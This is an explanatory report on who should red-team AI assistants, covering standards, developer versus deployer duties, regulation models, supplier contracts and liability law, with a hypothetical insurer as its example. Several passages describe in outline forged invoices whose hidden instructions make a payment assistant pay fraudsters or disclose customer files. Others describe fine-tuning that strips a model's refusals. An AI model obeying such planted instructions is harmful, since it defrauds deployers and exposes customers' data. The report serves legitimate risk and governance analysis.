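Singapore's guidance comes closest to instructions for testers. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, has produced a Starter Kit for testing the safety and reliability of applications based on language models. The 2025 consultation draft covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. As SmartCitiesWorld notes, Singapore's proposal for Part 8 builds on this work, so a business that uses the kit now may find the eventual international standard familiar.

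Singapore also runs a Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where businesses can try such tests on their own applications with specialist testers. This could help a deployer that has no red team. For security, Sotiropoulos recommends a companion guide from the country's Cyber Security Agency. The guide has an annex on technical testing.

An insurer that wanted to start testing this winter could take the division of duties from ETSI, the list of attacks from OWASP and the test methods from Singapore, but it would still need its own threat model.

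### What a certificate shows

All of these documents are voluntary, and only some can lead to certification. Independent auditors already certify businesses to ISO/IEC 42001, and Singapore has a national accreditation programme for that standard. A supplier may also show the insurer several other kinds of evidence, which are easy to confuse.

| What the supplier shows | What it supports | What it leaves open |
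|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An auditor found that the supplier has a system for managing AI that meets the standard | Whether the product resists attack |
| Its own statement that a product meets EN 304 223 | The supplier claims to have met the requirements | Whether anyone else checked, and how strictly |
| Report of a test based on OWASP's Top 10 | Testers tried certain kinds of attack | How many attacks they tried, how skilled they were, and whether the product has changed since |

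The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is probably the most impressive of the three but the least informative about a particular product. An auditor checks whether the supplier sets criteria for its systems and follows its own procedures, but doesn't normally test the assistant directly, for example by sending it forged invoices. A supplier could therefore do well by setting itself an easy test, passing it and keeping excellent records.

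A certificate still has some value, because a supplier with a working management system is more likely to know which model version it tested, who approved the release and what happened to each finding. But the insurer should read the certificate's scope, which may cover only one office or product line. A certificate held by the model's host also doesn't cover a product that another supplier built on the model.

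Schemes that examine products more directly are beginning to appear. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that BSI introduced schemes in October for language model performance, high-risk biometrics and product risk management. A performance assessment tells a buyer more about a product than a management certificate can. But performance may mean accuracy on ordinary questions, so the insurer would need to ask whether the assessors attacked the product.

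Certificates also go out of date quickly when systems change often. ETSI (2026) argued in January that one-off audits are no longer enough for AI systems that their makers keep updating or retraining. It published a specification, TS 104 008, for automated checks that continue while a system is in use. These checks should catch some changes that an annual audit would miss, but only if someone has chosen the right things to check. For example, a monitor that counts error messages would not detect a forged invoice that the payment assistant had paid without raising an error.

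## Should responsibility rest with the model developer, the deployer or both?

ETSI's standard assigns testing to both the builder of an AI system and its deployer. A legislator could instead put the whole duty on one of them, which would be easier to enforce and lead to fewer disputes later. There are good arguments for either choice, but neither works well for all three of the insurer's assistants.

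### The case for the model developer

The argument has three premises:

1. The duty to test should fall on whoever can find and fix a weakness most cheaply.
2. The developer can do so most cheaply, because it has the specialists, the training data and full access to the model.
3. One fix in the original model protects every business that uses it, while a thousand deployers would each have to repeat the same work.

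The first premise comes from the economics of accident law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to AI with the qualification that, if several parties could each reduce the harm, any party that faces no loss under the liability rule will invest too little in prevention.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) supports the third premise. A deployer that checks a system thoroughly pays the full cost, but the resulting knowledge and tools help every other deployer, so each has a reason to wait for someone else. In the paper's model, a deployer bears only a fraction of the harm its system does to society, and its checking effort falls to nothing as that fraction approaches zero. A developer has less reason to wait, because it can spread the cost of one test over all its customers.

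This reasoning works well for the model behind the payment assistant. If the developer makes a hosted model better at ignoring instructions hidden in documents, every customer gets the improvement with the next update. The reasoning works badly for the fine-tuned assistant, because a fix would not reach the copy on the insurer's machines. If the data team downloaded the repaired model and fine-tuned it again, the training might undo the repair.

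The second premise also covers only weaknesses in the model. The developer's testers, however skilled, cannot discover that an insurer's motor claims clerk can use the assistant it bought to open medical files. The free-riding argument is weaker here too, since an insurer that tests its own file permissions gets most of the benefit itself.

### The case for the deployer

A deployer knows what the system is for, who will use it and what harm a mistake would do. It chooses many of the safeguards, such as a cap on payments or a rule that a person must approve large claims. It also profits from the deployment, so it seems fair for it to pay to make the system safe.

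The argument from knowledge is strong for the payment assistant, because only the insurer knows how its invoices reach the model and what the payment tool can do. The argument from control is also strong for the fine-tuned assistant, because the insurer holds the parameters and nobody else can change them. The insurer has much less control over the bought assistant, because the supplier wrote its instructions and filters. The insurer can always decline to use that assistant, but it needs to know about a weakness to decide sensibly.

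The argument from profit applies to the developer and the supplier as well as the deployer, because all three earn money from the assistant. It is a stronger argument against making the claimant bear the loss, since the claimant neither chose the system nor profited from it.

Deployers also vary far more than developers do. A large insurer can hire a red team, but a dental practice with five staff and a booking chatbot probably can't. If the law required every deployer to find weaknesses in the underlying model, most would either ignore the duty or buy a cheap report and not act on it.

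### Why neither can do it alone

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues for shared responsibility. It cites the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who hold that an organisation can coherently answer for a failure only if it knew about the risk and could control it. In an AI supply chain, the knowledge and the control often belong to different firms. A rule that puts the whole burden on one firm therefore makes it liable for things it could not know or change.

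The paper gives three reasons why the business using a system may not know about a risk, and each applies to one of the insurer's assistants. Another firm may know about the risk but keep it confidential, as the supplier of the bought assistant might if it had found a fault but not fixed it. The firm that created the risk may not have noticed it, as when the insurer's data team weakens a model's refusals by training it on harmless files. Or the risk may arise only when several firms' products work together, as when the payment assistant reads a forged invoice and has a tool that can pay it.

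For the bought assistant, this argument supports a duty on the supplier to test the product and disclose which attacks succeeded, and a duty on the insurer to test the access it grants to staff. For the payment assistant, the developer should test how often the model obeys hidden instructions, and the insurer should test what happens when it does. Responsibility is shared least for the fine-tuned assistant, because the insurer has to run the before-and-after comparison. The insurer could run a much better comparison if the original developer published its test prompts and known failures.

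*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes keeping the regulated business primarily responsible and giving other firms a share based on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Microsoft funded the research, but the proposal would give regulators more reach over companies like Microsoft. The principle is sensible but hard to apply after an accident. If the developer contributed more to a loss but the insurer could have prevented it more easily, the criteria conflict.

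### How everyone can disclaim responsibility

If the payment assistant pays a forged invoice, each party could give a true account of its role. The model's developer could say that it published the model's success rate against hidden instructions, which was never 100%. The company hosting the model could say that it only ran the software. The insurer's technology team could say that it relied on the developer's tests, and the claims department could say that it relied on the technology team.

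*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* uses the term "accountability fragmentation" for cases where several firms contribute to a loss and each can point to a contribution it did not control. There may be no single firm that both knew of the danger and could have stopped it. A rule that requires such a firm is poorly suited to this kind of loss, because it could clear every firm even when some were at fault.

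Long supply chains also weaken companies' incentive to prevent harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Blame may then fall on the person closest to the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the person who approves the last step is exposed, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. At the insurer, the exposed person would be the claims handler who signed a rejection drafted by the fine-tuned assistant, perhaps after signing dozens of others that day.

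A workable rule has to name both the test and the firm that must run it, because telling everyone to test leaves the same gap as NIST's profile. It also makes sense for the insurer to be the one firm that answers to the person harmed, since the claimant has dealt with nobody else. The insurer can try to recover any compensation it pays from its suppliers, as far as its contracts and the courts allow.

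### When a modifier undoes the developer's work

Rules on model developers assume that people will use roughly the model the developer tested. Williams and colleagues explain how someone who modifies the model can defeat such rules. A developer might comply by training its model to refuse to give advice on obtaining chemical weapons, and someone else might then fine-tune the refusals away. The developer has still complied, but the rule does not protect anyone from the modified version.

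A modifier can also increase risk by making the model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques applied after training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most of the techniques studied improved benchmark results more than using five times as much computation in training would have. As of 2025, however, the team had found few verifiable cases of modified models causing harm, possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification was the cause.

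They compare three policy routes, which legislators could combine.

| Route | What it could involve | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers | Registering, testing the changed model, updating its documents, reporting incidents | A regulator can act directly against a dangerous change | Thousands of firms come under the rules, and some lack the access needed to find faults |
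| Make developers guard against modification | Testing likely changes, vetting customers, monitoring or limiting fine-tuning | The duty falls on a few well-resourced firms, some of which already do this | Many of the measures are impractical for open-weight models, and developers may ban useful changes |
| Add no new regulation | Clarifying negligence law or publishing voluntary guidance | Few compliance costs, and courts can deal with harms nobody foresaw | Firms may ignore guidance, and injured people may struggle to prove fault |

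Rules that apply only to developers also leave a loophole, because a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it is barred from doing itself.

Other industries already control changes to approved products. A company that makes a generic medicine must show regulators that it is equivalent to the original, for instance in its active ingredient, form and strength. In the EU and UK, the holder of a medicine's licence need only notify regulators of minor changes, but must get approval before making a change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. Fine-tuning a model resembles changing a medicine's formulation, and the same approach would require evidence that the fine-tuned model is as safe as the original.

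Aviation regulators require a supplemental certificate from a company that modifies a certified aircraft. If the company adds new wingtips to save fuel, it has to show that the wingtips are sound and that the whole aircraft is still safe with them attached. A very extensive redesign may need an entirely new certificate. The payment assistant is a close parallel because the insurer attached a new part to an unchanged model and needs to test the combination.

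Both comparisons have a weakness. Regulators approved the original medicine and aircraft against agreed standards, so they have a baseline for judging changes. Regulators have not approved most language models, and researchers still disagree about how to measure their safety. An insurer could show that its fine-tuned model is no worse than the original without showing that the original was good enough.

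Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start with voluntary guidance for both developers and modifiers. Governments that regulate developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Governments should also watch for harm from modified models and be ready to regulate a small group of modifiers if the other measures are not enough.

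In the team's sketch, a modifier would be in that group if the original model were already regulated and the modifier either had significantly altered its safeguards "intentionally or knowingly" or had another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. The modifier would then have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that it had brought the risk under control.

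This would spare most businesses but, like the AI Act's duties for deployers, it would give them a reason not to test. An insurer that finds its fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals may acquire new duties, while one that never tests has not knowingly altered the safeguards. A developer's warning about fine-tuning could partly address this by giving the insurer a reason to suspect a risk. Requiring anyone who fine-tunes a regulated model to test it before and after would be a firmer solution, but it would apply to many of the firms Williams and colleagues want to spare.

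### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

A rule on one firm also affects what other firms do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. It considers a developer and a "domain specialist", a firm that adapts the developer's model for one field and takes it to market. The supplier of the bought assistant is a domain specialist, and so is the insurer when it builds an assistant for its customers.

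The game starts when a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. The developer then raises the product's safety from zero to some level, and the specialist can raise it further. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing. Each firm tries to maximise its profit, which is its share of the revenue minus what it spends on safety.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split the revenue equally, their profits are:

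developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety the developer adds)²

specialist's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety the specialist adds)²

Without regulation, each firm adds safety until another small step would cost more than the revenue it brings in. Each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5. The developer has no reason to do less, because the specialist would still add only 0.25.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49 and asks nothing of the developer. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist will still do enough to comply, since its cost of 0.49² (about 0.240) is just below its revenue of 0.245. The developer gets the same revenue at no cost, so it stops investing, and the product ends up at 0.49, less safe than it was without the rule.

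The table gives the results of the paper's formulas under several rules. The firms split the revenue equally except in the third row.

| Rule | Safety the developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Same minimum, revenue split renegotiated | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.370 | 0 |
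| Minimum of 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The third row is the case Laufer and colleagues work through in their first version. Once the firms know the rule, they choose the revenue split that maximizes their combined profit, which gives the developer about 88%. A real specialist would be unlikely to sign a contract that leaves it with nothing, but safety also fell in simulations with other bargaining methods.

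A fall in safety from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but the fall can be larger. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety to that minimum, so a minimum of 0.38 would cut safety by almost a quarter. To avoid this range, a regulator would need to know how safe the product would have been without the rule.

Rules on both firms can double safety and raise both profits, as the last row shows. The firms wouldn't reach that result without the rules, which make each firm's promise believable to the other. If the developer raised safety to 0.5 and trusted the specialist to bring it to 1, the specialist would do better to stop at 0.75, earning about 0.313 instead of 0.25 and leaving the developer with only 0.125.

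A strict rule on the specialist alone also achieves a safety level of 1. The developer then does just enough work to stop the specialist from giving up, and keeps all the profit. So in this example, the case for adding a rule on the developer depends partly on safety and partly on who should pay for that safety.

### What the model leaves out

Laufer and colleagues extended the result in a revised version, where firms invest in performance as well as safety. They proved that at least one weak rule backfires whenever costs rise with the square of investment and the unregulated market would produce some performance and some safety. A rule on the developer alone never backfires in their model.

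These results apply to a simplified market where safety is a single number that everyone can measure, customers pay more for a safer product, and firms always meet the minimum or leave the market. In that market, a unit of safety from the developer is also as good as one from the specialist. That equivalence is doubtful for the payment assistant, because the insurer cannot retrain a hosted model to resist hidden instructions, and the developer cannot cap the insurer's payments. If neither firm can do the other's work, the developer has less opportunity to leave its own work to the insurer.

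In the paper's model, the specialist can never make the product less safe, which is plainly untrue of the fine-tuned assistant. The revised version acknowledges that fine-tuning can degrade safety but leaves the problem for later research. The model therefore probably overstates how well rules on the developer alone would work, since the specialist could undo some of the safety those rules required.

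The work later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The model shows how one firm may respond when a rule restricts another. Laufer explained in Fast Company Middle East that it does not measure the effect of any existing law. It also doesn't establish whether policymakers should use liability, audits, taxes or something else.

### A later model in which weak rules do not backfire

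*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a more detailed market and reaches a different result. One developer serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. The developer chooses how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each business. Each business decides how much safety training to add, and they all compete for sales. In the basic version, only the businesses bear the losses from accidents, such as fines or lost reputation.

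Tsoy measures safety work by the amount of training data that a firm collects for it. Let n stand for the developer's data and k for a customer's own. The developer's data suits the customer's task less well, so it counts as only n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If a customer wants a total of T, it collects

k = T − n^ρ, or nothing if the developer has already supplied enough.

A customer therefore does less when the developer does more, but the total never falls. A legal minimum below T changes nothing, because customers already exceed it. A minimum above T raises the total and never causes the developer to do less.

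Tsoy attributes the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of negotiations seems important. In the first version of Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree how to split the revenue before the developer does its safety work, so the developer earns nothing extra by saving the specialist money. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee afterwards, and the specialist will pay more for a model that saves it work.

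The developer may still do too little, because it receives only part of what its work is worth to customers. By Tsoy's formulas, the developer collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's combined profit if customers pay by subscription and do some safety training of their own, the two sides have equal bargaining power, and ρ is 0.5. Customers as a group would pay for more, but each negotiates alone.

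Open-weight models make this worse for the businesses that use them. In Tsoy's model, a customer that switches to an open-weight model generally ends up with less safety work in total, because it no longer benefits from the developer's additional training. The insurer is in this position with its fine-tuned assistant.

Tsoy also makes strong assumptions, including identical customers and perfect enforcement, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Neither model is based on data about real firms. But in both models, a minimum standard for the developer does not reduce safety unless it is so strict that firms leave the market. Their results differ only on the effect of a weak standard for firms further down the chain. A legislator unsure which model is closer to the truth would therefore be safer setting duties for both developers and deployers than a lenient one for deployers alone.

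In Tsoy's model, if a regulator moves part of the customers' existing liability to the developer, safety work and profits stay the same because the developer charges a higher fee. This result requires a customer who can negotiate. For an insurer that has to accept a hosting company's standard price and terms, it may matter a great deal which of them the law holds liable.

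## How do contracts and liability law divide the remaining risk?

Most businesses accept their supplier's standard terms, and the leading suppliers' terms leave the customer to bear most of the losses from a weakness in the model. People outside the contract, such as someone misled by a chatbot, can still sue the business. It may therefore owe far more than it can recover from its supplier.

### What the standard terms promise

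Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that use its hosted models, and OpenAI's equivalent is its Services Agreement. The OpenAI clauses described here come from the May 2025 edition. The current edition is dated 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Most of the clauses also appear in a version that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026.

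The insurer downloaded the model for its fine-tuned assistant, so a licence applies instead. Many open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family, use the Apache License 2.0, a general software licence from 2004.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Apache License 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise that the model suits the customer's purpose | None | None, only that the service will match its documentation | None |
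| Who judges whether it is suitable | Customer | Customer | User |
| Claims the supplier will cover | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only | None |
| Notice of model changes | None in the main terms | Only if an update "materially reduces" functionality | Not needed, because a downloaded copy stays the same |
| Limit on the supplier's liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments, with some exceptions | No liability unless the law requires it or the parties agree in writing |

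None of the three includes a specific promise that the model will resist attack. OpenAI's promise about documentation might help if the documentation guaranteed such resistance. But a score in a system card is the result of a past test, and may not count as documentation.

Suppose the insurer pays €50,000 a year for the model behind its payment assistant, and a fraudster uses forged invoices to take €400,000. The insurer would first have to identify a promise that the host broke, which is hard when the host sold the service "as is". Even if it proved a breach of contract, it would normally recover no more than €50,000.

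The rule on model changes is also weak. After OpenAI gives notice of a material reduction in functionality, the customer has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. The insurer would have to repeat its tests and choose an alternative in that time. The insurer might get no notice if an update made the model easier to manipulate, since the model could still do everything it did before. Anthropic offers to email customers when it changes its terms or usage policy, but that offer doesn't cover changes to the model.

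### Indemnities and the effect of fine-tuning

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's costs from a legal claim. Anthropic and OpenAI will defend a customer if, for example, a publisher claims that the model copied its text. They don't offer this protection if someone sues because an assistant gave out a medical file.

Fine-tuning can weaken the protection but does not automatically cancel it. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Business Terms* excluded claims arising from "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by anyone other than OpenAI. The May 2025 agreement mentions only "modification", so it is arguable whether fine-tuning is still excluded. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain a separate indemnity for the model's outputs. That indemnity excludes fine-tuned models only if the customer had no right to use the training files that produced the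 disputed output.

Other exceptions to the output indemnity matter more to the insurer. The customer loses the indemnity by disabling or ignoring relevant safety features, or by combining the output with other companies' products. Anthropic likewise excludes claims to the extent they arise from the customer's modifications or from combining its service with other technology. The payment assistant is such a combination, so the insurer should ask which copyright claims the host would still cover.

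Google's terms also need a close reading. On 29 May 2026, Google Cloud replaced the term "Fine-Tuned Google Model" with "Modified Google Model" and changed the definition. Its April list of indemnified services included Gemini models accessed through its main AI platform, but only versions on general release (Google Cloud, 2026). A business that builds on a preview version may therefore lack the extra cover.

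The customer also gives indemnities, and these can cost it more. Under the May 2025 agreement, the customer must cover claims against OpenAI that relate to any application the customer builds, and the liability cap does not apply. If a claimant sued OpenAI over the payment assistant, the insurer might have to pay for OpenAI's lawyers and any damages. Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity that mainly covers the customer's data and breaches of Anthropic's rules, but it is also uncapped and extends to the conduct of the customer's users.

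OpenAI's terms make users of its ready-made agents responsible for what the agents do, including payments, and require oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences. This clause may not apply to an assistant the insurer builds itself, but the general agreement already makes the insurer solely responsible for how it uses the model's outputs.

Large buyers can get better terms. In its terms for US federal buyers, OpenAI dropped the requirement that customers indemnify it, agreed to refund unused fees for discontinued services, and lifted the liability cap for injury or death caused by its negligence. It also gave up the right to suspend the service merely because a customer had broken the agreement. Federal law restricts what agencies can sign, so a private insurer can't expect all of these concessions, but it can use them as examples in a negotiation.

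### Permission to test a hosted model

In the federal version of its agreement, OpenAI still forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" of its services. A successful jailbreak does that, and the clause has no exception for customers testing their own products. Yet the same agreement makes customers responsible for evaluating whether the outputs suit their use.

An arbitrator might reconcile the two by finding that the duty to evaluate implies permission for some testing. That argument is strongest for tests of the insurer's own safeguards, such as whether a customer can exceed the payment cap. It is weaker for tests that hide instructions in a forged invoice, because OpenAI has trained its models to resist such instructions. It is weakest for prompts asking for weapons advice, which the insurer can leave to the developer to test.

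The penalties are serious enough to justify asking OpenAI before testing. The May 2025 text of the agreement lets OpenAI suspend a customer that violates it. A breach of the restrictions also removes the customer's protection against claims for indirect losses. The overall liability cap should still apply unless OpenAI could show wilful misconduct, which it might try to do because red-teaming is deliberate.

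Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy banned intentionally bypassing guardrails to obtain harmful outputs without the company's prior authorisation, so customers can at least ask for permission. The commercial terms allow Anthropic to suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules. A real attack on the payment assistant could therefore also lead to a suspension, so the insurer needs a manual way to pay claims.

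Google is a little more specific about what customers may test. In December 2025, Google Cloud clarified customers' rights to run benchmark tests, though these don't necessarily include attacks. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow evaluation and testing but generally forbid customers to show the outputs to third parties, which could prevent the insurer from hiring outside testers. Google exempts a list of preview models on its main AI platform from this rule.

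The fine-tuned assistant is the easiest to test legally, because the Apache licence doesn't restrict testing and the insurer runs the model on its own machines. Some other open-weight licences refer to an acceptable use policy, although only about a fifth of the popular models that Chae and colleagues examined had one. If the insurer's tests reach anyone else's computers, it also needs the owner's permission, because computer misuse laws apply whatever the licence allows.

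### Safe harbours and ways to report a flaw

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes a general solution in which AI companies make two promises to people who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A legal safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. Without the second promise, a researcher could lose access to the model halfway through a study and have no practical way to get it back.

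Researchers who test AI models in good faith have only partial legal protection. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but a company can still sue researchers or close their accounts. It is also unclear whether testing a model for biased or dangerous answers counts as "security" research.

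A company's reporting programme can give people permission to test its models, but only within the programme's scope. OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, excluded jailbreaks when it began in 2023. In 2024 Anthropic paid invited testers to find jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of dangerous request. Testers should read the current scope before starting, because an attack that one company rewards may break another's rules.

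These proposals and programmes mainly serve independent researchers. A paying customer can ask for something better, namely written permission in its own contract.

### Clauses a deployer should ask for

| Clause | What the supplier should agree to | What it adds to the usual terms |
|---|---|---|
| Access to test results | Share, in confidence, its tests of the finished product, including the attacks that succeeded | OpenAI offers a yearly audit report on its security controls, which is different from a test of the model's answers |
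| Right to test | Let the customer and its hired testers attack a separate copy with dummy data, and not treat this as a breach or suspend the live service | The customer no longer has to rely on implied permission |
| Notice of updates | Give a month's notice of any change to the model, its instructions or its filters, and keep the old version running meanwhile | Notice would cover changes in safety as well as lost functions |
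| Duty to fix | Respond to a reported weakness by a deadline that depends on its severity, or propose a way to limit the damage | OpenAI's standard terms expressly don't promise to correct defects |
| Named owner for each known weakness | Keep a shared list showing who is responsible for each weakness, by when, and what safeguard applies until then | Neither side can assume that the other is dealing with it |

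The last clause is the cheapest and would prevent many of the disputes that follow an accident. For example, if the host can't stop the model from obeying hidden instructions, the list might make the host's security team responsible for reducing how often it obeys them, and the insurer's payments manager responsible for the payment cap.

A supplier's promise gives the insurer little protection if liability for breaking it is capped at a year's fees. The insurer should ask for a higher cap for breaches of these clauses, and for the right to end the contract with a refund. The supplier of the bought assistant may well agree, because it wants to win customers. The company hosting the payment assistant's model has far more customers and less reason to bargain. If it refuses everything, the insurer can still reduce its exposure by limiting what the assistant may pay.

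### What courts have decided about chatbots and their suppliers

The best-known ruling against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

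Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why a passenger should check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that someone reasonably relied on, and awarded about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

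The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply easily to an insurer whose assistant misstates what a policy covers. Anthropic requires its customers to warn users to check the model's factual statements. Such a warning might have made Moffatt's reliance less reasonable, but an insurer that invites customers to ask about their cover can hardly tell them to ignore the answer.

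The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had provided no information about the nature of the chatbot. Evidence of sensible testing might have helped the airline show reasonable care, and testing the chatbot with refund questions might have revealed the error before any passenger relied on it.

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and Walters had suffered no loss. OpenAI had also warned users about errors and gave the court evidence of its work to reduce them, while Walters had no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done.

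Two other US courts have allowed cases against suppliers to proceed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California held in 2024 that a company selling software to screen job applicants could be liable for discrimination as an agent of the employers that used the software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a boy who died by suicide sued the maker of a chatbot app and Google. A federal court in Florida held in 2025 that the app could count as a product for some defect claims, and it allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any final ruling on whether the app was defective.

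These rulings concern people outside the supply contract. Disputes between a deployer and its model supplier rarely become public, because Anthropic and OpenAI both send them to private arbitration. Deployers therefore have little case law on how far the caps and exclusions would be enforced.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European law is about to make some of these claims easier. The revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

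Under the directive, only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, or loss of private data. The insurer could not use it to recover money it paid to a fraudster. A claimant could not use it to recover money that the fine-tuned assistant wrongly refused, because that loss is purely financial.

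Suppose instead that the payment assistant tells a customer that a flooded boiler is safe to switch on, and the house burns down. The damage is now to private property, but the insurer could still object that the assistant only gave information, which the directive's recitals say is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an inaccurate health tip did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. The customer would reply that the defect lay in the software that produced the advice. Courts will have to decide between these arguments, and their decision will matter a great deal for chatbot liability.

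The insurer would count as the manufacturer of the payment assistant because it built the system. The developer could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component, if the model was defective. For the fine-tuned assistant, the insurer might be the only party liable, since the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It isn't clear when a technology company that gives away a model falls within that exemption.

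A business also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product outside that company's control and then puts it into use. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a change is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee;
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

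This test sets no minimum amount of computation, unlike the one-third threshold in the AI Act guidelines, so a short fine-tuning run that made a product more dangerous could meet it. Comparing the product before and after a change would help a business judge whether the change meets the test.

If a weakness that remains after testing harms someone, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability to that person on the ground that a third party, such as an attacker, helped cause the harm. It can't limit that liability by contract either. The insurer might therefore have to pay for the whole house, even if its contract with the model's host lets it recover only a year's fees.

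### How a test record can help or hurt in court

Under the directive, an injured person who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. A red-team report on the assistant that gave the dangerous answer would be an obvious request.

Courts presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions, and a good test record is probably its best evidence.

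The directive doesn't require fault, so careful testing is not in itself a defence. Manufacturers generally have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but the insurer's own failure to find it is not enough. This defence would be weak against a claim based on prompt injection, which researchers and security agencies have described publicly for years.

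Care matters much more in a negligence case, where the court asks what a reasonable business would have done. Suppose a tester tells an insurer in March that four of 300 forged invoices led its payment assistant to disclose another customer's file. If nobody acts and a criminal obtains files the same way in June, the report proves that the insurer knew. But if a manager cut the assistant's access to files in March and recorded why the remaining risk was tolerable, the report is instead evidence of care. In Texas, the report could also support the statutory defence for violations found by testing.

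Not testing leaves a business with nothing to show that it took care, though some businesses may think it safer because it avoids creating an awkward document. A court can also find that a business should have known about a widely publicised weakness.

A business also cannot rely on keeping the results secret by sending them to its lawyers. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, even though a law firm had commissioned it. The bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit. A routine red-team report would be at least as hard to protect. A lawyer can still give confidential advice about the findings in a separate document.

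In US federal courts, a claimant generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, so the insurer has no legal reason to delay a fix for fear that it will look like an admission. The rule doesn't protect an earlier report that recommended the repair, which gives the insurer a strong legal reason to act on reports promptly.

### Insurance exclusions and testing conditions

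The insurer buys its own liability cover, which may no longer include AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurance companies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. A narrower form, CG 40 48, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.

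The insurance group W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional services. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. Under this wording, a policyholder could lose cover for a professional negligence claim because an AI assistant drafted the letter at issue.

These exclusions depend on the technology involved, so even an excellent test record would not restore the cover. A deployer should read its general, professional, directors' and cyber policies together before launch, since each may treat the same incident differently. It should also check whether its supplier has cover, because an indemnity from a small software company is worth little if the company can't pay.

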